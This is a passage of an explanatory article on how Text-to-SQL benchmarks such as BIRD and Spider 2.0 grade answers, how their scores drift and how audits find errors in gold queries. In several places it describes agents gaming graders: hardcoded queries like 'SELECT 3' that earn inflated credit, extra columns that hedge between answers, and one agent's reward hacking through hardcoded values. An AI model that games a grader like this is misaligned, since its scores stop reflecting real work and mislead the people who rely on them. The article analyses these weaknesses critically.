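  SELECT name, math FROM students ORDER BY math DESC LIMIT 5
) ORDER BY math
```

The two sets of names are equal, so the second query passes too. Li and colleagues acknowledge this kind of false positive but estimate that fewer than 1% of BIRD's questions ask for a particular order. Ranking questions make up 20.3% of the benchmark, but most of them ask only who is in the top five or which river is the longest.

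Column order causes the opposite error. Take a request for the orders from Lisbon, with the name of each buyer, in the original shop data. A user would hardly care which column comes first:

| Query | Result as a set of rows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT name, amount ...` (gold) | (Ana, 20), (Chloe, 15) | |
| `SELECT amount, name ...` | (20, Ana), (15, Chloe) | fails |

The same rule rejects a query that adds a useful column. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* that a request for a list of customers could call for ids, names or both, but most graders accept only the version in the gold query. They also note that grading programs differ in how they treat columns, row order and empty results. Execution accuracy can therefore mean slightly different things in two papers that use the same questions. DualSQL, a later training method, uses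 a stricter comparator than BIRD's.

BIRD is more lenient than Spider about ties. Since July 2023, when several rows tie for the highest value, a query for that value passes whether it returns one of them or all of them, according to the benchmark's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*.

### The valid efficiency score

BIRD's valid efficiency score (VES) adds run time to execution accuracy. For $N$ questions, Li and colleagues define it as

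$$\mathrm{VES} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(V_n, \hat{V}_n)\cdot\sqrt{\frac{E(Y_n)}{E(\hat{Y}_n)}}$$

Here $Y_n$ is the gold query for question $n$, $\hat{Y}_n$ is the model's query, and $E$ is the run time. The first factor is 1 if the two results match and 0 if they don't, so a query with a wrong result scores 0 however fast it is. The square root reduces the effect of extreme run times. A correct query that runs four times as fast as the gold query scores 2, and one that takes four times as long scores 0.5.

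Take a benchmark with three questions, where each gold query runs for one second:

| Question | Model's run time | Results match | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 s | yes | √(1/4) = 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 s | yes | √(1/0.25) = 2 |
| 3 | 0.01 s | no | 0 |

The VES is 2.5 divided by 3, or 83.3 on a scale where 100 means matching the gold query in both result and speed. This is higher than the execution accuracy of 66.7% because the fast query's gain offsets all of the slow query's loss and part of the wrong query's loss.

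The same thing happened on the leaderboard. Dividing a system's VES by its execution accuracy gives the average credit per correct query. The table shows test scores from the BIRD website as of July 2024.

| System | EX | VES | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 92.96 | 90.27 | 0.97 |
| Distillery with GPT-4o | 71.83 | 77.74 | 1.08 |
| ExSL with granite-20b-code | 67.86 | 80.40 | 1.18 |
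| GPT-4 | 54.89 | 60.77 | 1.11 |
| ChatGPT, step-by-step prompt, no evidence | 28.95 | 49.69 | 1.72 |

ExSL's accuracy is four points lower than Distillery's, but its VES is higher. The last row, for ChatGPT, is the strangest. An average credit of 1.72 would mean that its correct queries typically ran about three times as fast as queries that experts had chosen partly for their efficiency. On the development set, the same setup averaged only 1.25.

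A few extreme cases are a more likely explanation. ChatGPT had about 518 correct answers on the test set, and their credits add up to about 889. If all but ten ran as fast as the gold queries, the other ten would each need a credit of about 38, which requires running about 1,450 times as fast as the gold query. BIRD allows run times of up to 30 seconds, so a gold query that takes 30 seconds and a model's query that takes 20 milliseconds would produce a credit that large.

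The BIRD team stopped using VES for new submissions on 4 August 2024 because the ratio has no upper limit. According to the team's notice, a system whose queries are mostly slow can therefore still get a high score from a few extremely fast ones.

### What the run times measure

An upper limit on the credit would not remove the noise in run times, since the same query can take longer when the computer is busy with something else. To reduce this noise, Li and colleagues run every query 100 times on the same processor, discard times more than three standard deviations from the mean, and average the rest. Over ten repetitions of this procedure, VES had a standard deviation of 0.043 on the development set and 0.025 on the test set. The paper doesn't give the unit. If these are percentage points, the noise is negligible, but if they are on the formula's 0-to-1 scale, 0.043 is 4.3 points, which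 is more than the gap between most neighbours on the leaderboard.

The filter can also miss slow runs. If 90 runs take 1 millisecond and 10 take 11 milliseconds, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 3. The cutoff is then 11 milliseconds, so the filter keeps all ten slow runs. They double the query's average time from 1 to 2 milliseconds and cut its credit by about 30%.

Hardware and caching can also affect the ratio, though the paper has no measurements of this. If one query spends its time reading from the disk and the other calculating, a faster disk speeds up only the first and changes the ratio. A computer that is twice as fast at everything leaves the ratio unchanged because it halves both run times. The repeated runs probably also favour queries that read a lot of data, because the data may already be in memory after the first run. In that case, 99 of the 100 measurements would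 miss the wait that a user would notice.

The speedup in one of the paper's own examples may come from caching. ChatGPT wrote a query that counts club members from Maryland with `COUNT(*)`, and the specialists replaced this with a count of the member ids, for a reported time saving of 67.93%. Both versions have to go through the same joined rows, so it is unclear why the second would need only a third of the time. If it ran right after the first, the data may already have been in memory.

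The result also depends on the database's setup. An index is an extra structure that lets the software find matching rows without reading the whole table. In another of the paper's examples, adding two indexes cut the run time of a ChatGPT query by 87.27% without changing the query. The same query could therefore earn a different credit after someone adds an index.

On a small database, even a bad query plan takes almost no time to run. In the small shop's database, a query that goes through all the orders once per customer would score nearly as high as a good one. BIRD's databases are much larger than Spider's on average, but their sizes vary widely, and a single 4.5 GB database makes up more than an eighth of the total. Nobody seems to have measured how much of VES comes from databases large enough for a good plan to run measurably faster than a bad one.

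VES also measures speed relative to the gold query, which may be slow. The experts chose the more efficient of two queries, but a third could be much faster. Li and colleagues set no upper limit on the score because, they say, it would be impractical to anticipate the fastest possible query. When their specialists rewrote ten correct ChatGPT queries by standard rules, run time fell by an average of 77.75%. If a gold query could be improved that much, a model can earn a credit of about 2.1 for writing what a database specialist would consider normal SQL. Another model that writes equally good SQL earns only 1 on a question where the annotator was more careful.

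The fastest queries may be those that skip part of the work. If the gold query takes a second to count the buyers in a large shop and returns 3, `SELECT 3` might return the same answer in a tenth of a millisecond. It would then receive a credit of 100, while a copy of the gold query would receive 1. Lucky queries, which return the right answer despite a missing join or `DISTINCT`, would often gain in the same way, though by less. Li and colleagues exclude queries that fetch wrong values, but lucky queries fetch the right ones. No one has compared the run times of lucky and correct queries, so we don't know how often this inflated the published scores.

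Rewriting a query to run faster can easily change its meaning, as the paper's three examples show. Each rewritten query is supposed to return the same results as the original. One finds the ages of users from Vienna who have a badge. The original checks whether each user's id appears in a list of badge holders. The rewritten version joins users to badges and takes 99.92% less time, but it lists a user with three badges three times. BIRD compares results as sets, which hides the duplicates. Another query finds the owner of the account with the largest loan. The original sorts the loans and keeps the first, whereas the rewritten version selects every loan equal to the maximum, including ties. Only the third rewritten query, which counts members, is equivalent to its original on every database.

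These problems are more serious in training, where some developers add run time to the reward. The model writes thousands of queries, too many to time each one 100 times, so its reward would be noisier than VES. The model would also learn to skip work if the reward gave extra credit for it.

### Mini-Dev, R-VES and soft F1

In June 2024 the BIRD team released Mini-Dev, a set of 500 development questions for cheaper and faster testing. It comes in versions for the database systems SQLite, MySQL and PostgreSQL. The team converted the queries with a translation program, then refined them by hand and with GPT-4 Turbo. According to the team's guide, GPT-4 got 47.8% right in SQLite, 40.8% in MySQL and 35.8% in PostgreSQL. BIRD's main version uses only SQLite, so scores on it may not carry over to the other systems.

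Mini-Dev also introduced two scores, which the team described as a beta version meant to reduce bias. The reward-based valid efficiency score (R-VES) still compares run times, but it assigns a fixed reward to each range of the ratio instead of letting the score grow with the ratio. If the top reward were 1.25, the rewritten Vienna query could score no more than that, while VES would give it about 35 for the same speedup over the original.

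R-VES adds little information beyond execution accuracy in the team's own results. For the 13 systems tested in SQLite, R-VES is 94% to 98% of execution accuracy and ranks them in the same order. Either the systems' correct queries are about equally fast, or the score is too coarse to separate them on these databases. Beating the gold query still seems to earn a bonus, since Mixtral in PostgreSQL has an R-VES of 14.16 but an execution accuracy of only 12.40. The limit stops a fast lucky query from outweighing dozens of other answers, but such a query still gets the top reward, so the limit doesn't help tell lucky queries from correct ones.

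The soft F1 score deals with results that are almost right. F1 is a standard way to combine precision, the share of the returned items that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct items that were returned:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In its simplest form, F1 compares the individual values in two result tables. Suppose the gold result is (Ana, 20) and (Chloe, 15), and a model returns only the two names. Both returned values are correct, so precision is 1, but the gold result has four values, so recall is 0.5. The F1 is 0.67, while execution accuracy would be 0. If the calculation ignores the order of values within a row, a result with swapped columns gets full marks.

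In SQLite, soft F1 is between 1.4 and 4.9 points higher than execution accuracy for every system. GPT-4, for instance, scores 47.80 on execution accuracy and 52.69 on soft F1. Some of the extra points fairly credit answers with harmless differences in format, but others go to answers with errors that matter, such as a sales report with one wrong total, and the score can't separate the two. Soft F1 also gives full marks to an incorrect query that happens to return the right result.

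### Official corrections

The BIRD team has corrected its public data several times. In September 2023 it checked the whole development set and fixed every error it found. The corrections alone raised ChatGPT's score from 37.22% to 42.24% and GPT-4's from 46.35% to 49.15%, so the errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong and had lowered the weaker model's score more. The team made further changes to Mini-Dev in July 2025.

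A more thorough revision of the development set followed on 6 November 2025. According to the dataset card for BIRD (2025), the team reworded ambiguous questions, made the evidence more accurate and corrected gold queries. The BIRD team's list of datasets also includes a filtered training set from September 2025 with about 6,600 questions, roughly 30% fewer than the original. Development set scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version of the set, and papers that train on "the BIRD training set" may be using quite different data.

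### The leaderboard in 2026

The leaderboard ranks systems by execution accuracy on the hidden test set. The best score rose from 54.89% for GPT-4 in July 2023 to 71.83% for Distillery in July 2024. *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had reached 82% by 27 August 2026.

Many of the top systems work in several stages. They may search the database for relevant values, write many candidate queries, repair those that fail, and choose one. Their scores therefore reflect all these stages as well as the model. For this reason, BIRD has a separate Single Trained Model Track, which Google Cloud describes as restricting complex preprocessing, retrieval and agentic frameworks. Systems on this track can still generate several answers per question and choose among them, as Google's entry did when it scored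 76.13%.

Before that, Databricks had led the track with 73.5%, ahead of a previous best of 71.8%. It trained Qwen 2.5 32B Coder Instruct, an open model, with reinforcement learning on BIRD's training set and no extra data. In June 2026 The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini-SQL2 led the leaderboard with 80.04%. The article doesn't name the track, but Gemini-SQL2 most likely led among single models, since multi-stage systems had already passed that score. If so, the best single model was only about two points behind the best system of any kind that summer.

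Zhu and colleagues also put two general-purpose models, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5, in the mid-80s, but consider them too expensive for large numbers of queries. Both scores are above the 82% they give for the leaderboard, so they don't appear to be official entries. All of these scores are below the human score of 92.96%, but the annotators behind that score helped write the gold queries.

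## Spider 2.0 and company-scale databases

The average BIRD database has 54 columns, few enough to list in a model's prompt. A company's data warehouse can have thousands, and each database system has its own dialect of SQL. For *Spider 2.0*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected databases closer to that size, with data such as web traffic from Google Analytics and sales records from Salesforce. The best system they tried solved 21% of the 632 tasks. Methods based on GPT-4 had already reached 91.2% on the original Spider and 73.0% on BIRD.

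### Wider databases and longer queries

Lei and colleagues accepted only databases with more than 200 columns or a nested structure, in which a single cell can contain a list or record. They took their queries from tutorials, forums and real projects, and left out short ones. The table compares Snow, a variant hosted entirely on the cloud platform Snowflake, with the two older benchmarks. Query length is measured in tokens, which here are pieces of text separated by spaces.

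| Benchmark | Columns per database | Tokens per gold query | Special functions per gold query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 27.1 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| BIRD | 54.2 | 30.9 | 0.4 |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 812.1 | 161.8 | 6.8 |

The source queries were public, so a model might have seen them in pretraining. Eight annotators rewrote them to make memorization less useful. They changed details such as a filter or the answer format in 84% of the examples, and the meaning of the question in 42%. For example, a query about page views in a web shop became one for the share of visitors who go from a product list to a product's own page.

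Some tasks also require the agent to read a separate document. In one, the agent must count sessions per channel in December 2020, but the database has no channel column. The document defines 18 channels by rules. For example, a session counts as "Paid Social" if its source contains a name such as "facebook" or "tiktok" and its medium marks it as paid. The query has to extract the source and medium from a nested column and apply all the rules. The tested agent solved 11.5% of the tasks with such documents and 26.6% of the rest. Lei and colleagues found that the agent usually had the right plan but failed to turn the document's rules into SQL.

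SQL dialects add another difficulty because their syntax differs. BigQuery unpacks a nested list with `UNNEST`, while Snowflake uses `FLATTEN`. BigQuery databases also often lack declared foreign keys, so the model has to infer from names and descriptions which columns link two tables.

Such a database is hard for a model to take in at once, so Lei and colleagues built Spider-Agent, a program that lets the model explore the database with commands and trial queries before it answers. GPT-4o scored 12.98% on Snow with Spider-Agent. It scored 2.20% with DAIL-SQL, an older method that prepares a prompt and asks the model for the query, although GPT-4o with DAIL-SQL had scored 86.6% on Spider.

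### The variants

Spider 2.0 has had four settings, and a score on one says little about the others.

| Setting | Tasks | Where the data are | What the system must deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 547 | Snowflake | the result of a query |
| Lite | 547 | BigQuery (214), Snowflake (198), SQLite (135) | the result of a query |
| Original agent setting | 632 | six database systems | a text answer, a table or a changed database |
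| DBT, since May 2025 | 68 | DuckDB | the missing part of a data project |

The last setting is named after dbt, a tool companies use to build clean tables from raw data with many SQL files that depend on one another. The annotators took a working project and deleted the files behind one or more of its tables. The agent has to find what is missing, write the files and run the project. The instruction can be as short as a request for a daily report on sales activity, because the project's configuration files already describe the columns. According to the *Spider 2.0* repository, XLANG Lab, the research group that maintains the benchmark, replaced the original agent setting with this smaller one to make testing quicker.

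In the 2024 paper, Snow and Lite tested whether a system could write SQL from a prepared schema and documents. The maintainers have since recommended using agents for both. They now ask for files of result tables instead of the queries, so a grader can't check how the system produced a table.

### How Spider 2.0 grades an answer

Spider and BIRD run the gold query and the model's query on the same database. Snow's grader instead compares the model's result with a table that the annotators computed in advance and stored. Its comparator also works by column. If $v$ is the stored table, $\hat{v}$ the submitted one and $v_i$ a column of values, the answer is correct when

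$$\forall v_i \in v: \; v_i \in \hat{v}$$

Spider 2.0 accepts a submitted table if it contains every column of the stored answer, in any order, and ignores extra columns. In the small shop, a query for the Lisbon orders passes even if it swaps the name and amount columns or adds the city, while BIRD would reject either change.

The annotators could relax the rule further for individual questions. One task is to report how the "Magnificent 7" stocks have performed since the start of the year. It doesn't specify which columns to include, so the grader checks only the ticker symbol and the percentage change. Another setting determines whether row order counts.

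Some questions have several reasonable answers, so the grader stores several tables for them and accepts a match with any one. According to Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Spider 2.0-AIFunc*, each task originally had one gold query. The maintainers added alternatives as teams submitted valid queries with different results. Snow now has 1,544 stored tables for its 547 questions, according to the documentation of Emergence AI's *Spider2-E*, a corrected version of the benchmark.

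The maintainers released the stored answers so developers could grade their own systems, but gold queries are public for only 121 of the 547 questions. At least three annotators reviewed each question, yet a later audit found annotation errors in more than half of those with public gold queries.

Ignoring extra columns prevents many false negatives, but it also lets a system hedge. After Ana has placed her second order, the shop has three buyers and four orders. A model unsure whether to count buyers or orders can return both:

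```sql
SELECT COUNT(customer_id), COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM orders
```

The query returns two columns, 4 and 3. It passes because one of them matches the stored answer, 3, although a user wouldn't know which number is correct. Lei and colleagues report that their rule doesn't increase false positives in practice, and argue that the answers take too much computation for a model to exploit the grader easily. That is plausible for a model that wasn't trained on this score, but using the score as a reward would encourage a model to add columns whenever it was unsure.

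Checking columns one at a time could also miss wrong pairings. The Lisbon result has Ana with 20 and Chloe with 15. If the grader ignores row order in each column separately, a table that gives Ana 15 and Chloe 20 passes, because both columns contain the right values.

### Scores at launch and in 2026

The Spider 2.0 paper, which Lei and colleagues later updated with newer models, reports similar best scores in all three settings. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 23.77% on Snow and 21.36% in the original agent setting, and o3-mini scored 23.40% on Lite. The agent with o1-preview completed 10 of the 78 dbt projects then in the benchmark.

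At the end of May 2026, a system called Native mini led the Snow leaderboard on the website of XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* with 90.31%, followed by an entry from AT&T and RelationalAI with 86.28%. The latest figures for Lite and DBT come from an undated post by the investor Tunguz, who gives best scores of 37.84% and 39.71%. Snow's best score at the time of the post was 59.05%, 31 points lower than in May 2026, so the Lite and DBT figures are probably out of date too.

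Much of the improvement on Snow comes from the software around the model. Claude 4 Sonnet scores 25.78% with Spider-Agent, 38.39% with Chat2DB's agent and 61.43% with Meituan's WindAgent.

Some of the rise from 24% to 90% may also come from changes to the benchmark. In July 2025 the maintainers reworded Snow questions to remove ambiguities, and in October they repaired the grading program and updated the scores they considered affected. Several of the oldest leaderboard entries still match the paper to the second decimal, including GPT-4o at 12.98% and o3-mini at 19.20%, so the maintainers probably didn't rerun these systems on the reworded questions. If so, the 24% and 90% scores are based on somewhat different questions.

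### When the data change

A stored answer can become wrong when the data change. Suppose the shop had three buyers when the annotators ran the gold query, so they stored 3 as the answer. If Dan then registers and places an order, a correct query returns 4 and fails, while `SELECT 3` passes. Spider and BIRD avoid this problem because everyone tests on the same copy of the database files. Spider 2.0-Snow's databases are in the cloud, and some of their owners keep updating them.

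Emergence AI, a company that builds agents for questions about business data, examined how much this matters. In 2026 it ran its own agent on Snow and checked every answer that didn't match a stored table. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* attributes 28 of the 32 mismatches to the benchmark:

| Cause, according to Emergence AI | Mismatches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data changed | 20 | a home price index rose from 6.55 to 6.8 |
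| Database systems differ | 5 | BigQuery has a statistical function that Snowflake lacks |
| Data no longer available | 3 | the owner of Dutch map data withdrew access |
| Agent's query was wrong | 4 | a missing rule for breaking ties |

Differences between systems arise because many Snow questions began as BigQuery questions. Even when both systems can run a query, small differences in decimal arithmetic or in how they handle map shapes can change the answer. For a question about overtaking in Formula 1, the stored count was 28, but Snowflake returned 20.

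If all 28 are faults in the benchmark, they make up 5% of Snow, and a perfect system would score about 95%. But Emergence AI was judging its own agent, and not every case is convincing. One supposed data change affected only the order of the rows, which could also come from a missing tie-breaking rule, a mistake the company counts against its agent elsewhere. In another, a ranking of counties became a ranking of states, which could come from a data update or from a query that groups by the wrong column. In a third, an Ethereum balance changed sign, and the company writes in its documentation that the cause may be the direction of the calculation.

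In such cases, rerunning the gold query would have shown whether the data had changed since the annotators stored its result. But only two of the 20 questions had a public gold query. For the other 18, Emergence AI could compare the stored table only with its own agent's result, so a mismatch could have come from either a change in the data or a mistake by the agent.

The company removed 23 questions from its corrected version, the 20 with changed data and the three without data. For the five differences between systems, it added its agent's results to the accepted answers. If the original run covered all 547 questions, the agent matched 515 of them, or 94.1%. On the corrected version, the agent would fail four of 524 questions and score 99.2%.

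One of those four failures was reward hacking in the broad sense, because the agent's query contained hardcoded values. The corrected grader gives 0 to queries without a `FROM` clause, such as `SELECT 3`, and to queries that use a list of conditions to translate identifiers into long prewritten answers. `SELECT 3 FROM orders LIMIT 1` would still pass under these rules.

Emergence AI also changed how the grader treats empty results. The original grader fails any query that returns no rows, even if the stored answer is also empty. The corrected grader passes a query when both are empty, which is fairer to correct queries but again rewards queries with a filter that no row can satisfy.

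The maintainers don't seem to have replied publicly to the analysis, and their 2025 repairs came before it. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc*, a July 2026 paper that shares several authors with Spider 2.0, reuses Snow's questions but discards those from a small number of databases whose tables may be updated over time. That supports Emergence AI's general point, though not its count of 20.

### Benchmarks without a fixed answer table

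In *Spider 2.0-AIFunc*, a query can return different results even on a fixed database. The benchmark's 465 questions require SQL functions that run a language model inside the query, for example to sort customer reviews by type of complaint. Snowflake can replace that model at any time, which would make the stored labels out of date. Liu and colleagues therefore run the gold query and the system's query in the same period and compare the results. They also ran each gold query at least 65 times before release and dropped questions whose answers remained unstable. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 70.3%.

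Running the gold query alongside the system's query would also have handled most of the changed data in Snow, if the gold queries were right. It can't help when an owner withdraws the data. The comparator still ignores extra columns, so a system can hedge here too by returning several candidate columns.

A data project can instead be graded by checking its output against rules. Snowflake's *A Data Engineering Benchmark for AI Agents* describes 103 tasks in which an agent builds or repairs part of a dbt project for a retailer with 579 source tables. Tests check the finished tables against business rules and unusual cases. A rule might require, for example, that each customer's total equal the sum of that customer's orders. Such a rule remains valid when a customer places a new order, but the tests can catch only mistakes that someone thought to test for.

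The best combination was Claude Opus 5 with Snowflake's agent, which solved an average of 73.8% of the tasks over three attempts. It solved only 64.1% of them in all three attempts, so a single run overstates how often a company could rely on it. Snowflake ran this comparison of its own product with competitors' products.

None of this deals with vague questions, which Emergence AI considers the central problem for such systems. One Snow question asks how many days passed between the first visit and first transaction of each visitor who bought something in February 2017. The company lists 11 points the question leaves open, such as which date field to use, which time zone applies and what counts as a visit. Storing several accepted answers covers only the interpretations someone has already thought of.

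An analyst would ask what an ambiguous request meant, and BIRD-Interact, a later benchmark from the BIRD team, makes this part of the test. The system can question a simulated user to learn which reading the annotator had in mind, and a follow-up request builds on the first. The system succeeds if its final SQL passes test programs on the database, but its score also depends on how well the simulated user answers.

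LiveSQLBench, from the same team, addresses memorisation by adding new databases and questions over time, since a model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. An incorrect query can still pass if the grader runs it on only one set of data and it happens to return the right result.

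## The audit of gold queries in BIRD and Spider 2.0

Running queries on more databases doesn't help when the gold query is wrong. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) found annotation errors in 263 of the 498 items in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%), and in 76 of the 121 items in Spider 2.0-Snow with public gold queries (62.8%). When they corrected a sample of BIRD questions and graded 16 systems again, the leader dropped to seventh place. Both error rates depend heavily on what counts as an error, and the new ranking is based on only 100 questions.

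### An AI reviewer and its human checkers

An AI reviewer called SAR-Agent, which runs on OpenAI's o3 model, first examined every item. It read the question, evidence, gold query and schema, ran trial queries on the database, and reported whether the item was correct and clear. Reviewing a BIRD item took about five steps and cost $0.44, and reviewing a Spider 2.0 item cost $1.11.

One BIRD question asks what percentage of the trading cards without a power value are in French. The gold query joins the cards to a table of translations, so it counts a card once for each of its translations and returns 13%. SAR-Agent counted 31,053 cards without a power value, found that 14,892 of them had a French version, and got 48%.

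The researchers then checked every item the reviewer had flagged. Two of them judged each item independently, and all four discussed any disagreements. They confirmed 228 of the 274 flagged items in Mini-Dev (83%) and 70 of the 79 in Spider 2.0-Snow (89%). They also searched other items on the same databases for the mistakes they had seen, and for BIRD they included errors that the Arcwise team's SQL experts had found in an earlier audit. This added 35 items for BIRD, 23 of them from Arcwise's list, and six for Spider 2.0.

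Nobody checked all the unflagged items from scratch, so some errors probably remain. The overlap with Arcwise gives a rough idea of how many. SAR-Agent found 138 of Arcwise's 161 faulty items, or 86%. If it also found 86% of all faulty items, its 228 confirmed finds imply a total of about 266, close to the 263 in the final count. But some errors are easier to spot than others, so this estimate is too low. In later work on BIRD's training set, the reviewer missed many errors.

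There could also be a bias in the other direction, because the researchers read SAR-Agent's reasons before making up their own minds, and a persuasive report may have swayed them. In their study of Spider, Pourreza and Rafiei at least hid which query was the gold one.

### Four kinds of error

Jin and colleagues sort the errors into four patterns. An item can have several, so the columns add up to more than the totals.

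| Error pattern | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't do what the question asks | 77 | 37 |
| The query misunderstands the data or the schema | 152 | 44 |
| The query or the evidence gets the subject matter wrong | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 |
| Items with at least one error | 263 | 76 |

A reviewer can spot the first kind by comparing the question with the query, without opening the database. For example, a Spider 2.0 question asks for the weather in July 2019 within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a spot in the Persian Gulf. The gold query contains `ST_POINT(26.75, 51.5)`, but Snowflake's `ST_POINT` takes the longitude first, so the query searches for weather in north-western Ukraine.

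Errors about the data are the most common kind in both benchmarks. BIRD's database of Californian schools has a column, `rtype`, that separates schools from school districts. The column is described as "unuseful", and at least five gold queries about schools omit the filter `rtype = 'S'`, so they can include districts too. In another BIRD database, a student club's event can have several rows in the budget table, but the gold queries don't add them up.

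A reviewer needs some knowledge of the subject to spot the third kind of error. One question asks which state special school has the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The evidence equates this with "K-12", and the gold query sorts the schools by their K-12 enrolment. But the K stands for kindergarten, so a school with a large kindergarten could wrongly rank first.

A question is ambiguous if it has several reasonable readings that lead to different results, or if it doesn't specify the output. In seven Spider 2.0 items, the gold query removes the quotation marks from its result, so a system fails if it keeps them, even though the questions don't ask for their removal.

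These errors don't all affect scores in the same way. When the evidence contains the mistake, as with K-12, a system gets full marks by following the evidence and fails by correcting the mistake. The same applies to at least nine questions about patients' ages, where the evidence subtracts the year of birth from the current year and so makes anyone who hasn't yet had their birthday that year a year too old. Although 52.8% of items contain an error, a good system probably loses points on a smaller share.

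### Why other audits found fewer errors

Other researchers have checked some or all of the same BIRD development set. Arcwise checked the Mini-Dev subset in 2024. *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL* (Wretblad, Gordh Riseby and colleagues, 2024) examined the questions about a bank's database. For *MCI-SQL* (2026), a paper on a new Text-to-SQL system, ten graduate students spent 15 days checking the whole set.

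| Audit | Items checked | Items with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Arcwise | 498 (Mini-Dev) | 161 (32.3%) |
| Wretblad and colleagues | 106 (financial) | 52 (49%) |
| *MCI-SQL* | 1,534 (whole development set) | 412 (26.9%) |
| Jin and colleagues | 498 (Mini-Dev) | 263 (52.8%) |

Arcwise's count and the 52.8% refer to the same items, and the count behind the 52.8% includes all of Arcwise's errors plus 102 more. Some of the additions come from a stricter standard, because Jin and colleagues checked specialist terms against outside sources. For example, Formula 1 counts a driver who covers 90% of the winner's distance as a finisher, but several gold queries leave out drivers who finished a lap or more behind.

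The 49% is not directly comparable to the 52.8% because Wretblad and colleagues also counted spelling and grammar mistakes, which make up 23 of the 72 errors they found in the financial questions. Only 22 of the 106 gold queries (21%) were wrong. The error rate also varies by database. In samples of 20 questions each, 45% of the items about Californian schools had some error, compared with 15% of those about superheroes.

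The error count in *MCI-SQL* is low partly because the students kept a faulty gold query if the corrected one returned the same result. They also didn't correct misleading evidence unless it made the question ambiguous, so they may not have counted a wrong formula for ages.

None of these lists is complete. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) reports several wrong gold queries that it says earlier work missed, including one that returns a card's id instead of its name.

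The Spider 2.0 rate may be out of date, because the benchmark has changed since the audit. The audit used the gold queries of 20 August 2025, and the maintainers updated them on 29 October. The new queries may contain fewer errors, but an update doesn't guarantee this. Jin, Choi and colleagues had counted 80 faulty items in *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, an earlier version of the study, before the maintainers reworded many questions in July 2025. After the rewording there were still 76, and six items had gained a new error. One reworded question asks for a percentage of motorcyclist deaths but defines it as deaths divided by collisions, which can exceed 100%.

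An error rate of 62.8% is also hard to reconcile with the top Snow leaderboard score of 90.31% in May 2026. One explanation is that the updates and extra accepted answers have fixed most of the errors that affect grading. Another is that developers, who can download the stored answers, have tuned their systems to match the wrong ones. The 121 audited items may also have a higher error rate than the 426 whose gold queries are not public.

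### Sixteen agents graded again

To measure the effect on scores, Jin and colleagues drew 100 random questions from BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 in which they found errors. They changed the gold query in 41 items, the question in 19, the evidence in 17 and the schema description in one. For six items they also added rows to the database, because a wrong query returned the same result as the corrected one.

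One of the six asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The gold query sorts the lap times as text, which puts "11:00.365" before "2:05.000" because 1 comes before 2. No lap in the data was slow enough for this to matter, so the query still returned the right answer. The researchers inserted a lap of just over 11 minutes to expose the mistake. They also reworded the question, which hadn't said which year's race it meant or whether the answer should be a name or an id.

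They then ran all 16 open-source agents from the BIRD leaderboard that they could reproduce. The table shows eight of them, with each agent's rank among all 16 in brackets. Each question is worth one point.

| Agent | Original questions | Only gold queries corrected | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73 (1) | 69 (13) | 71 (7) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71 (2) | 71 (7) | 69 (11) |
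| GSR | 66 (4) | 75 (3) | 68 (13) |
| GenaSQL | 64 (6) | 75 (3) | 81 (1) |
| CHESS | 62 (7) | 80 (1) | 81 (1) |
| DTS-SQL | 60 (9) | 58 (15) | 56 (15) |
| MAC-SQL | 58 (14) | 70 (10) | 75 (5) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56 (15) | 58 (15) | 52 (16) |

After all the corrections, 12 agents scored higher and four scored lower. CHESS, which uses GPT-4o to write several candidate queries and tests them, gained the most. On 12 questions, it was marked wrong at first but marked right when only the gold query changed, and in 11 of these its original query matched the corrected gold query. In five of the 12, the annotators had forgotten `DISTINCT` inside a `COUNT`.

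Like the annotators, OpenSearch-SQL left out `DISTINCT` on four of those five questions, including the one about French cards. It had earned a point for each, while CHESS had lost a point on each for answering correctly. Before the correction, OpenSearch-SQL was nine points ahead of CHESS. Correcting these four questions alone shifted the gap by eight points in CHESS's favor. SFT CodeS-15B, a 15-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the task, lost two points for the same omission.

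### How much of the new order is chance

For a random sample of $n$ questions, the standard error of a score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers. With 62% correct on 100 questions, it is 4.9 points. CHESS's original score over many such questions could plausibly lie anywhere between 52% and 72%, a range that includes the scores of all the other agents except Contextual-SQL. Comparing two agents on the same questions is not much more precise. If they disagree on 20 of the 100, the difference between them still has a standard error of up to 4.5 points.

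The agents' original scores were also close together. Ten of the 16 scored between 56 and 62, and six questions separated seventh place from fifteenth. GSR answered two more questions correctly after the corrections but fell nine places because other agents gained more.

The agents faced the same 100 items before and after the corrections, however, so an unlucky sample can't explain why their order changed. Sampling error does affect whether we can expect a similar effect from correcting all 1,534 questions. For CHESS, a similar effect is very likely. The corrections turned 26 of its answers from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. For SFT CodeS-15B, nine answers went from wrong to right and 13 from right to wrong, and a split at least that uneven would occur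 by chance about half the time. Its drop from 56% to 52% is therefore weak evidence that corrections hurt it.

The agents' randomness adds some noise. CHESS gained a net 22 points on the corrected questions but only 19 overall, so it must have lost three points on the uncorrected questions, probably because it wrote different queries the second time.

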